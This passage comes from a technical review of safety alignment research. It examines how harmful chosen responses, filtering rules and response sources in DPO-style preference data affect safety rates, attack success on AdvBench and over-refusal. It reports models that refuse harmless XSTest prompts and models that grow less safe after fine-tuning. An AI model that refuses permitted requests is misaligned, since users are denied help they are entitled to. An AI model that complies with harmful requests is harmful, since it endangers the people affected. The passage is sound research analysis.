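| SafeDPO, margin of 10 | 97.2% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 4.9 |

Kim and colleagues also report a second set of results, from the newer cost model. In that set, the three DPO variants score 37.6%, 49.8% and 75.7%, and SafeDPO scores 96.9%. The figure for the starting model comes from this second set, but the two sets differ too little to affect the comparison.

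Removing the pairs with an unsafe chosen response raised the safety rate by 12 points under the newer cost model, with little loss of helpfulness. This further supports the weak reading. The model still gave unsafe responses to about half of the prompts, and Kim and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is insufficient.

SafeDPO without a margin uses every pair in DPO-SAFEBETTER plus the swapped ones. Kim and colleagues describe its safety rate as comparable to that of Safe RLHF, an older method that uses PPO with separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF scored 89.0% here. If the two rates are comparable, adding the swapped pairs improved the safety rate by far more than deleting the harmful chosen responses did.

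The pairs that survive simple filtering may explain why. When one of these pairs has an unsafe rejected response, annotators also found the safe response more helpful, so a model can fit the pair by learning to give more helpful answers, without learning much about safety. In a swapped pair, the safe response is the less helpful one, so a model can fit both kinds of pair only by learning to prefer safe responses.

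SafeDPO without a margin follows the same data rule as Xu and colleagues' run without both-unsafe pairs. Both rank safe responses above unsafe ones, rank two safe responses by helpfulness, and exclude pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Xu and colleagues obtained a safety rate of 80.8%, somewhat below the level that Kim and colleagues report. The two studies used different SFT stages and evaluators, which is a reason to give little weight to the exact size of any gain.

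SafeDPO's safety rate was between 95.5% and 97.9% across models from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters. But cleaner pairs do not remove likelihood displacement, which Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute to the form of the gradient in DPO-type losses.

### When DPO left the model less safe than before

DPO on helpfulness labels provides the best evidence in these experiments for the strong reading. The safety rate fell from 45.3% to 36% under the older cost model, and by about 7 and 10 points under the other two judges. Chance variation among 800 prompts would not normally produce falls this large, though another training run might give a different result. Kim and colleagues repeated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF with three random seeds, but not the DPO variants.

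DPO-SAFEBETTER is a control that helps explain the fall. It started from the same model and used the same kind of label, but its safety rate rose by about 4 to 6 points, depending on the judge. The safety rate fell only when the data included pairs with an unsafe chosen response, so the fall wasn't an inevitable result of training for helpfulness.

GPT-4's side-by-side judgements are less consistent. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with those of the SFT model, using three prompts. With two of them, GPT-4 judged the helpfulness-trained model's response more harmful more often than the SFT model's (40% to 17% and 42% to 34%, with the rest tied). With the third, it judged the helpfulness-trained model's response less harmful in 28% of comparisons and more harmful in 23%. These comparisons measure which response is worse, not how many are unsafe, so they can disagree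 with the safety rates.

Training on harmlessness labels had the opposite effect, raising the safety rate from 45.3% to 73% under the older cost model, even though that dataset still contained both-unsafe pairs. Harmful chosen responses therefore don't reliably make a model less safe. The result depends on how the other pairs are labelled, especially those with one safe and one unsafe response. Harmlessness labels favour the safe response in those pairs, while helpfulness labels sometimes favour the unsafe one, which trains the model to make the safe response less likely.

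Every DPO variant followed SFT on the safety dataset. If the SFT data included harmful responses, the model had already learned to imitate them to some extent before the first measurement, and comparing the variants would miss this effect. The effect was probably modest, because Xu and colleagues' Alpaca model, a similar model with no training on the safety data, had a safety rate of 41.6%, close to the 45.3% of the SFT model here. These two rates are only roughly comparable, since the papers may have used different test prompts.

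### Estimating the effect of both-unsafe pairs

DPO-SAFEBETTER removes all pairs with a harmful chosen response, whether the rejected response was safe or also harmful. Only the pairs with two harmful responses test whether a correctly labelled harmful response does damage, and the main results don't separate them from the others.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues added the safety margin to the ordinary DPO variants to test whether it could improve safety without the swapping rule.

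| Training data | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels, all pairs | 38.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness labels, no unsafe chosen responses | 50.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Harmlessness labels, all pairs | 76.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |

They present these figures as evidence that a margin can't replace swapping. But when a pair keeps its original order and the unsafe response was chosen over a safe one, the term $h_l - h_w$ is −1, so the margin makes the loss smaller instead of larger. With $\Delta = 10$, the weight on such a pair starts at about 0.00005, so the pair has almost no influence on training unless the model moves very far.

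At that setting, the run on all helpfulness pairs was effectively training on safe-over-unsafe, both-safe and both-unsafe pairs. The filtered run, which left out only the both-unsafe pairs, had a safety rate of 62.1%, compared with 51.6% for the unfiltered run. That 10.5-point difference is the clearest estimate in these papers of how much both-unsafe pairs reduce the safety rate when helpfulness labels determine the chosen response. It has the same weakness as the filtering result from Xu and colleagues, because the unfiltered run also had a lower proportion of safe-over-unsafe pairs.

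The unfiltered run's 51.6% is also above the starting model's 45.5%, so the both-unsafe pairs didn't bring the model below its starting level when the unsafe-over-safe pairs had almost no effect on training. This suggests that the drop without a margin came largely from unsafe-over-safe pairs, which swapping can correct. But the margin also doubled the initial weight on safe-over-unsafe pairs, and that extra safety training may have hidden some of the damage from the both-unsafe pairs.

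Both-unsafe pairs seem to do less harm under harmlessness labels. With a margin of 10 for both methods, DPO on harmlessness labels gave safe responses 93.9% of the time, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. Both favour the safe response in every mixed pair, but SafeDPO discards both-unsafe pairs and uses helpfulness to rank two safe responses. The gap is only about 3 points, though SafeDPO gave fewer than half as many unsafe responses.

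A larger drop in safety under helpfulness labels would fit the earlier prediction that imitation is a greater risk when annotators prefer harmful responses for their detail. Safety rates can't confirm that imitation is the cause, because they don't show whether the model imitated the chosen responses or shifted probability to other harmful answers.

### Over-refusal and human judgements

A model can raise its safety rate by refusing too much. Kim and colleagues tested for this with XSTest, whose safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game, often resemble dangerous ones. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the responses and counted both partial and full refusals of safe prompts as over-refusal.

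| Method | Safe prompts refused | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100.0% |

On XSTest, removing the unsafe chosen responses (DPO-SAFEBETTER) raised the safety rate from 14.5% to 26.5%, and the model refused only one of 250 safe prompts. SafeDPO responded safely to all the unsafe prompts but refused 31 of the safe ones. Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict constraint. The swapped pairs and the margin are more likely causes in practice, because DPO-SAFEBETTER also trains without harmful chosen responses and almost never refuses a safe prompt. The comparison has no XSTest results for the SFT model, so it can't show whether DPO on helpfulness labels lowered safety.

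Kim and colleagues also asked five people to judge two responses from each of three models to 100 test questions. The raters judged 43% of the SFT model's responses safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 94.3% for SafeDPO. The 43% is close to the 45% from the cost models, which lends some support to the automated safety rates. The evaluation didn't include the ordinary DPO variants, so it doesn't directly test the benefit of filtering.

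The human judges differed sharply from the automated ones on helpfulness. They rated 86.8% of the SFT model's responses helpful, but only 49.9% of SafeDPO's. They had to count an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the request was harmful, such as how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. GPT-4 tended to mark harmful answers as unhelpful, so its helpfulness scores partly measured safety. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare only pairs in which both responses were safe. It preferred SafeDPO's response to the one from helpfulness-trained DPO 62% of the time, which suggests that the safer training didn't simply produce empty answers.

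### Safety-first labels and scores

Other researchers have put safety ahead of helpfulness without removing pairs in which both responses are unsafe. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline called DPO-safe-first, which chooses the more helpful response if both are safe and the more harmless response otherwise. Xu and colleagues used the same rule to merge their labels. According to the paper's description, the less harmful response is still the chosen one when both are unsafe, although the formula in the appendix covers only pairs with at least one harmless response.

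On the harmlessness scale in these experiments, scores below zero indicate unsafe responses. Llama-3.2-3B averaged −2.27 after SFT on Alpaca and −0.17 after DPO with the safety-first rule. Its helpfulness score also rose, from 0.25 to 0.89. Training on data that probably included pairs with two unsafe responses again made a model with little safety training less harmful. There was no filtered run, so it is unclear whether cleaner data would have improved the model further.

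Another method in the same paper did much better with the same dataset. Liang and colleagues trained separate models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and the reverse of each. They then subtracted the parameters of each reversed model from those of its counterpart and added the differences to the starting model. The combined model scored 3.59 for harmlessness and 1.39 for helpfulness. These runs also used both-unsafe pairs, so those pairs can't be the main reason for the weak result from DPO-safe-first. The combined model was more cautious, though. Its Llama-3.1-8B version had a refusal score of 10.1% on harmless questions, compared with 6.7% for DPO-safe-first.

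A developer can also relabel pairs using a single score that combines helpfulness and harm. *BSO* describes two such methods, CDPO and CAN, which subtract a weighted harm score from a helpfulness score or use an equivalent combination. Both require extra reward and cost models to construct the training data. Unlike SafeDPO's rule, a combined score can mark one response as preferred when both are unsafe. It can also rank an unsafe response above a safe one if the unsafe response is helpful enough and the weight on harm is small.

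Kim and colleagues trained two versions of CAN on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with different weights. The choice of weight had a large effect on one version. A harm weight of 3.2 gave it a safety rate of 90.6% and a helpfulness score of 0.6. Reducing the weight to 0.15 cut the safety rate to 48.4% and raised helpfulness to 5.4. The other version's safety rate stayed between 40% and 50% at every weight they tried, from 0.1 to 2.0.

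### Requiring an absolute level of safety

A filter can check directly whether the chosen response is good enough. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, use one to train a "safety patch", a short set of learned vectors that goes before the user's prompt and leaves the original model unchanged. They take the chosen response from a safer model and the rejected one from the model they want to fix. A risk score $S$ then determines whether to keep the pair:

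$$S(y_w) < \tau_{\mathrm{winner}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |S(y_l) - S(y_w)| > \tau_{\mathrm{margin}}$$

The first condition, called the Acceptable Winner Filter, removes pairs that only rank one harmful response above another. The second removes pairs in which the two responses are too similar in risk. In the toxicity experiments, the winner's Perspective API score could be no higher than 0.5, and the two scores had to differ by at least 0.3. A pair with scores of 0.40 and 0.80 would pass, but a pair with scores of 0.60 and 0.95 would fail because the better response is still too toxic, even though the difference is large enough.

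How well an absolute threshold works depends on the score it uses. Perspective is suited to measuring toxicity, but it missed nearly all the unsafe responses in Duan and colleagues' audit of PKU-SafeRLHF. In experiments on harmful requests, Arif and colleagues instead used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and kept a pair only if the classifier labeled the chosen response safe and the rejected response unsafe.

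The patches greatly improved safety. With Llama-2-7B, the share of test prompts that produced at least one toxic response in 25 attempts fell from 99.2% to 12.5%. Arif and colleagues call the filtering essential, but the ablations they describe vary the training stages and the patch's length and initial values, so they don't isolate the filter's contribution.

Strict filters can also discard most of a dataset. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the rule behind PiKacHHU, which requires a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, kept only 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The SafeRLHF experiments showed that removing pairs with two safe responses, as this rule does, can make a model safer but much less helpful.

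*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) keeps some of that information by changing what counts as a rejected response. Its method samples several answers to each prompt and uses reward and cost models to choose one that is informative and clearly safe. If none of the other answers is unsafe, the method can use a safe but unhelpful one as the rejected response, which teaches the model to avoid needlessly brief refusals.

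If none of the sampled answers is safe, the method skips the prompt. This prevents a harmful answer from becoming the chosen response, but it leaves out the prompts on which the model is most likely to comply every time, where an example of a safe response would be most useful.

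## Experiments that replace the human-chosen responses

When the chosen response in a pair is harmful, a developer can replace it rather than discard the pair, and keep the rejected response as an example of what to avoid. In distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O), a method designed by Duan and colleagues, the model generates the replacements itself. They designed D2O because they believed that DPO teaches models to imitate harmful chosen responses, so their experiments can also test that belief.

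### What goes wrong with harmful responses alone

A developer could train the model to make harmful responses less likely without using a chosen response. The crudest method is gradient ascent, which raises the ordinary training loss on the harmful responses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why this can ruin a model. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training never reaches a minimum. The gradient also stays large after the model has stopped giving a harmful response, and each further step changes parameters that the model needs for other responses.

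They demonstrated the problem by trying to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget biographies of fictitious authors. Under gradient ascent, the model's general performance soon collapsed and it wrote gibberish. When it was trained to forget 1% of the authors, results peaked at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply.

DPO without its chosen response is gentler. Zhang and colleagues call this version negative preference optimisation (NPO). Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

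$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the harmful response becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 0.2 once the response's log-probability has fallen by 22. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, logistic regression, the parameters drift far more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent. The distance they travel grows with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, rather than in proportion to the number of steps.

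Zhang and colleagues got their best results by combining NPO with an SFT term on data the model was supposed to remember. Up to a point, the SFT term improved both forgetting and general performance. They suspect that it preserves the normal form of an answer while the NPO term removes particular facts. The generated responses in D2O have a similar purpose.

### How D2O works

Duan and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B and 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, they took one response whose absolute label was unsafe.

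They then had the model answer each prompt 11 times, each time with a different "moral instruction" in front of the prompt, which produced 154,176 responses. The instructions included avoiding legally questionable or dangerous advice, giving an answer suitable for children, and using the tone of a caring friend or therapist. They left out the instructions during training and testing, so the model learned to answer an ordinary prompt as if it included an explicit request to be careful.

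The loss compares the average over the $K = 11$ generated responses, $y_1$ to $y_K$, with the single harmful response $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \rho(y_i) - \alpha \log \rho(y_l)\right)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the same as in DPO, with the original Alpaca as the reference model. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 0.1 in the main experiments. The general method allows a different reference model for each term. It also allows the model to generate fresh responses during training, but using a fixed set instead barely changed the results.

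With one generated response and $\alpha = \beta$, D2O's loss is identical to DPO's. Duan and colleagues also ran DPO on 11 ordinary pairs, each matching a different generated response with the same harmful response, and found it less effective than D2O. They argue that averaging dilutes the influence of any generated response that happens to be harmful. DPO also averages its updates over the 11 pairs, but it weights each pair separately, while in D2O all 11 responses share one weight.

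Suppose, with invented numbers, that two generated responses are each paired with the same harmful response. One is a refusal whose implicit reward already exceeds the harmful response's by 2. The other helps with the crime, so its probability has fallen along with the harmful response's, and the gap between their implicit rewards is still 0. DPO gives the refusal's pair a weight of 0.12 and the other pair a weight of 0.50, so it trains the model most strongly toward the response it shouldn't learn. D2O averages the two gaps first and gives both responses a weight of 0.27. This could explain why a few bad samples do less harm under D2O, although Duan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

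They instead offer a theorem that D2O's probability of preferring the generated responses is at least as high as the average of DPO's probabilities for the separate pairs. The inequality in the proof holds when the gaps are positive, but not in general. For example, with gaps of −2 and 0, the D2O probability is 0.27 and the DPO average is 0.31. Even where the theorem holds, it compares two quantities in the training objectives, so it doesn't imply that the trained model will be safer.

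### Results on Alpaca-7B

The harmfulness and helpfulness scores in the table come from two models that the Peking University group trained on its own safety data. The harmfulness model agreed with human labels on about 70% of test comparisons, and the helpfulness model on about 74%. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the original Alpaca's. GPT-4 could also score the two responses equally, so a model that wins less than half the time can still be an improvement.

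| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | n/a |
| SFT on rejected responses | 2.77 | −10.72 | 16.1% |
| SFT on chosen responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% |
| SFT on generated responses | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% |
| Harmful responses only | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on Alpaca's responses, labelled by GPT-3.5 | −0.73 | −10.43 | 45.5% |
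| DPO with generated positives | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| DPO on the full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

"DPO with generated positives" uses the same 11 responses per prompt and the same human-labelled harmful responses as D2O. The full dataset has 297,394 human pairs, while the smaller human-pair runs use one pair per prompt.

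D2O reduced harmfulness the most and won the most comparisons, but it made Alpaca less helpful. DPO with the same generated responses reduced harmfulness less and left the helpfulness score almost unchanged. Neither method noticeably lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. SFT on the generated responses cut that score from 38.6% to 27.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

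Two college students also compared how the original Alpaca, DPO on the full dataset and D2O answered 200 test prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They found D2O's answers the least harmful and about as helpful as DPO's. The students agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they didn't see answers from the smaller DPO runs, so the human evaluation doesn't cover the comparison between human-chosen and generated responses.

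Training on harmful responses alone didn't ruin Alpaca in these experiments. Removing the chosen response from DPO's loss gave much the same scores as DPO on human pairs. Duan and colleagues also ran gradient ascent, balanced with truthful answers from another dataset. They describe the outcome as catastrophic unlearning, but the model seems to have barely changed. It scored 1.21 for harmfulness and 38.63% on MMLU, compared with 1.36 and 38.61% for the original.

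### Did harmful chosen responses hold DPO back?

Duan and colleagues report that the harmlessness scores of the DPO model's outputs had two peaks, one of them close to the average score of the rejected responses, while the scores of D2O's outputs had a single peak. They attribute the lower-scoring DPO peak to the model learning from harmful chosen responses.

Incomplete safety training could produce the same two peaks. A model that has learned to refuse some prompts but still complies with others will also have one cluster of safe outputs and one of harmful outputs. Some examples in the paper fit this explanation. When a user asked what would be easy to steal from a store like Walmart, both the original Alpaca and the DPO model suggested goods to take, so DPO had failed to remove that behaviour rather than introduced it. The position of the lower peak doesn't distinguish between the two explanations,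 because the chosen and rejected responses had similar scores. It would help to know whether the original Alpaca's outputs already had two peaks, but Duan and colleagues mark only the mean score.

The scores in the table rule out the strong reading for this model. Every method that used human pairs made Alpaca less harmful, including three variants of DPO that scored between 0.55 and −1.40, even though many of the chosen responses were probably harmful. Duan and colleagues state that the DPO pairs shared D2O's unsafe responses. If those pairs otherwise resembled the dataset as a whole, the chosen response was also harmful in about 56% of them.

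The results fit the weak reading better. DPO's score improved from −1.02 with human-chosen responses to −2.97 with generated ones, although the harmful responses were the same. The run with generated responses had 11 times as many pairs, which might account for some of the improvement. But D2O with a single generated response per prompt also produced a less harmful model than DPO on human pairs, though a considerably less helpful one. Replacing the human-chosen responses therefore seems to reduce harm even without the extra pairs.

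More data can make up for noisy chosen responses, at least on the harmfulness score. DPO on the full dataset scored −3.16, slightly better than DPO with generated positives. The full dataset has about 21 times as many chosen responses as the smaller sample, with the same faults. If each harmful chosen response did serious damage, adding hundreds of thousands of pairs with the same proportion of harmful chosen responses should not have helped this much. GPT-4 still preferred the model with generated positives more often.

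In one ablation of D2O, Duan and colleagues trained a model without any positive response. It scored −0.91, compared with −1.02 for DPO on human pairs. Dropping the human-chosen responses therefore made almost no difference, though it should have produced a safer model if those responses had done more harm than good. The safe responses among them may have roughly offset the harmful ones.

In the other ablation, Duan and colleagues kept the generated responses but sampled them without the moral instructions. The score was 1.09, barely better than the original Alpaca's and much worse than the score from training with no positive responses. So Alpaca's ordinary responses, many of them harmful, cancelled most of the benefit of training against the human-labelled responses. The model may have become more likely to give harmful answers like those in the sample, or the sample may have kept it close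 to its original behaviour. Its helpfulness score stayed fairly near the starting value, which fits the second explanation.

This result also changes how to interpret D2O's success. Duan and colleagues describe the unsafe responses as the only human supervision during training, but people also wrote the instructions that made the generated responses safer, and much of the gain depends on those instructions. The run with GPT-3.5 labels also suggests that sampling from the model is not enough by itself. Both responses in those pairs came from Alpaca, and the trained model was slightly more harmful than the one trained with DPO on human pairs.

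The exact ranking of methods is somewhat uncertain because the settings matter about as much as the choice of method. DPO on human pairs scored −1.02 with $\beta = 0.1$, 0.06 with 0.3 and 0.50 with 0.5. The lowest $\beta$ tried gave the best score, so a smaller one might have improved DPO further. Halving $\beta$ in D2O moved its score from −4.27 to −6.22, a bigger change than the gap between D2O and DPO on the full dataset.

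### The same data on a safer and a less safe model

Duan and colleagues repeated the main experiments with two other models. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had been through SFT and DPO before release. They first trained Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba, to follow instructions. The table shows harmfulness scores.

| Training | Alpaca-7B | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −14.93 | 5.61 |
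| SFT on chosen responses | −0.35 | 0.96 | 2.40 |
| SFT on generated responses | −1.44 | −15.50 | −0.71 |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | −14.64 | 4.30 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −15.13 | −3.81 |

The three models started up to 20 points apart, but after SFT on the human-chosen responses they were within 3 points of one another, as we would expect if they were imitating those responses. SFT moved each model towards the harmfulness of the training responses, which made Alpaca and Qwen2 safer and Phi-3-mini much less safe. Fine-tuning alone can't explain Phi-3-mini's decline, because the model stayed very safe after SFT on generated responses to the same prompts. Those responses were presumably also closer to its usual way of writing, so their content may not be the only reason it stayed safe.

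For SFT, the strong reading can be true when the starting model is safe enough. The evidence for DPO is much weaker. Phi-3-mini's score worsened by only 0.29 after DPO on human pairs, and three DPO variants also made it slightly more harmful, with scores from −14.65 to −13.45. All four runs still left the model far safer than SFT on the chosen responses did.

Improving the generated responses made little difference to harmfulness at this level of safety. When Duan and colleagues had Phi-3-mini correct its own answers and used GPT-4o to filter them, D2O's harmfulness score improved only from −15.13 to −15.35, while its helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

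### Chosen responses from stronger models

If weak models write bad chosen responses, a developer might replace those responses with ones from a stronger model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that this can backfire. They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and trained each with SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then ran DPO on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, keeping the prompts fixed and changing the source of the responses.

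They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
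| Human-chosen | Model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Human-chosen | Human-rejected | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
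| Best of model's own | Worst of model's own | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

The safest models learned from pairs of their own responses. Their average attack success rate was 14%, compared with 54% when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o. Experiments with HH-RLHF prompts gave a similar pattern. The source of the responses made hardly any difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

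Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to superficial cues. When GPT-4o writes every chosen response and the model in training writes every rejected one, the model can reduce the DPO loss by learning to write more like GPT-4o, without learning anything about safety. In their example, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which leaves the pairs with almost no weight in the DPO gradient.

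Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, as a measure of how obvious the cues were. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but was less accurate when both responses came from the same model. Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier had moderate difficulty. They suggest that pairs that are very easy to separate teach style, while very hard ones may carry too little information about safety.

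The researchers couldn't identify the cues. When they paired human-chosen responses with the model's own, they matched the average lengths, removed stray formatting and kept only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt. Attack success was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, respectively. A less visible difference in style could still be responsible, but so could something other than style.

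The way responses were labeled is a plausible alternative explanation. The three worst strategies labeled a response as better because of its source, without checking whether it was safer than the model's own response. All the strategies that averaged below 30% used a reward model or human annotators to compare the responses. This difference coincides with most of the gap in safety. The strategies that picked the best and worst responses from several models averaged 22% and 28%, so the additional benefit of using only the model's own responses is much smaller than the gap between 14% and 54%. *More is Less* also describes versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model pairings in which a reward model chooses between the responses, but its full results table omits them.

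The two strategies that use human-chosen responses differ in their rejected responses. The average attack success rate was 26% with human-rejected responses and 57% with the model's own, so harmful chosen responses alone can't explain the difference. Human annotators had compared the responses in the original pairs, but not in the new ones. Because the model had just been through safety SFT, some of its own responses may have been refusals, and DPO would then have trained it to prefer a harmful answer to a refusal.

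That explanation works less well for GPT-4o, which usually refuses harmful requests. But if the model in training also refused, the pair would contain two refusals, and training on such pairs reduced refusals in the SORRY-Bench experiments. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They also don't give attack success rates for the models before DPO, so it isn't clear whether the worst strategies made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

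The measure of harm is imperfect too. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Several models only described what such a script should do, without providing code, and GPT-4o still gave their responses the highest harm score. On a cruder measure, which looks for standard refusal phrases, responses from all eleven models did better than the model's own in five of the six cases and tied in the other. This measure misses refusals in unusual wording, so GPT-4o's judgements are probably more reliable, but the advantage of self-generated responses depends on using GPT-4o as the judge.

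Self-generated data can fail for other reasons as well, as it did in the second DPO attempt by Menezes and colleagues.

### When the two responses are too similar

Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *SAFER-INSTRUCT* about where responses should come from. They suspected that a model learns little from DPO when both responses come from a single model, because they are too alike.

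Their method builds each preference pair backwards, starting with harmful text that people have already written, such as hate speech or posts about illegal activities, which becomes the rejected response. A LLaMA model trained to infer a prompt from a response then writes a request that could have produced the text. GPT-4 checks that the request is unsafe to answer, writes the chosen response, and evaluates that response for safety. The dataset has 10,254 pairs. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of them and found that 99% had a suitable chosen response and all had an inappropriate rejected one.

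Shi and colleagues trained Alpaca on this data and, separately, on HH-RLHF. In both cases they used 9,000 pairs, half for safety and half for helpfulness, and ran SFT on the dataset before DPO. They tested the models on 300 prompts from each of three datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Training | HH-RLHF prompts | BeaverTails prompts | Safer-Instruct prompts | Average |
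|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 53.0% | 17.7% | 39.6% |
| SFT on HH-RLHF | 85.0% | 80.7% | 47.0% | 70.9% |
| SFT and DPO on HH-RLHF | 86.0% | 81.7% | 47.7% | 71.8% |
| SFT on Safer-Instruct | 79.7% | 74.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| SFT and DPO on Safer-Instruct | 94.7% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 85.9% |

After SFT on HH-RLHF, DPO changed the outcome for only two or three prompts in each set of 300. DPO on the Safer-Instruct data raised the average safety rate by 17 points. The gain was nearly as large on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails prompts as on Safer-Instruct prompts, so it didn't come only from testing on prompts similar to the training data.

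Shi and colleagues speculate that similarity between the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair may be one reason for the difference, but they didn't vary similarity by itself. The datasets also differ in whether each pair contrasts a safe response with a harmful one. Every good Safer-Instruct pair does, while many HH-RLHF pairs contain two harmful responses or two safe ones.

The Safer-Instruct results are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument about superficial cues. A classifier should easily tell GPT-4's prose from Reddit posts. In a second version of the dataset, every chosen response was the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," which makes the cue as obvious as possible. Yet the model trained on this version responded safely to 95.0% of the prompts, compared with 85.9% for the model trained on GPT-4's responses.

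The helpfulness half of the training data may have prevented the model from relying on style alone. In those pairs, the chosen response was a helpful answer to a harmless request, and the rejected response was one of the refusals from the safety half. The same refusal was chosen for a harmful request and rejected for a harmless one, so the model had to take account of the request. *More is Less* paired GPT-4o's responses with a model's own responses without this balance.

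Shi and colleagues give two possible reasons why the fixed refusal worked better than GPT-4's responses. GPT-4 may occasionally have written harmful content that its own check missed. It also tended to answer malicious requests with safe content instead of refusing, which could have taught Alpaca that answering them was acceptable. The chosen response would then be harmless, but a less capable model that imitated the willingness to answer might not keep its own answer safe.

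A model trained on a fixed refusal can learn to use it too widely. In the forgetting experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" about the fictitious authors also tended to give that answer to common-sense questions. Alpaca trained with the fixed refusal scored 4.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 4.78 for the version trained on GPT-4's responses and 4.43 for the original. The helpfulness pairs probably limited the damage, although MT-Bench doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

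## Training on harmful responses after a model has learned to refuse

Many of the preference experiments so far started from models that often complied with harmful requests, so they had little safety to lose. A chat model that already refuses can become less safe in two ways. It can stop refusing and give harmful responses it could already write, or it can adopt the content or manner of the harmful training examples. Only the second is imitation, but a safety rate does not distinguish between them.

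Researchers who study models that have learned to refuse usually train them on data in which every example is harmful. This is a much stronger treatment than training on a preference dataset in which some chosen responses are harmful and others are refusals. The results show what harmful examples can do to such a model, but a typical safety dataset would probably have a smaller effect.

### Harmless data can also lower safety

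A drop in safety after fine-tuning doesn't prove that harmful examples caused it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets with no safety-related questions. Both models then complied with substantially more of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, whichever dataset they were trained on. The researchers describe the models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions, so the models may have had little refusal training before the fine-tuning.

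Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance rose only slightly by the end of training, so most of the increase from training on the datasets' original answers seems to have come from their unfamiliar content. This fits the earlier result for Phi-3-mini, which stayed safe after SFT on generated responses.

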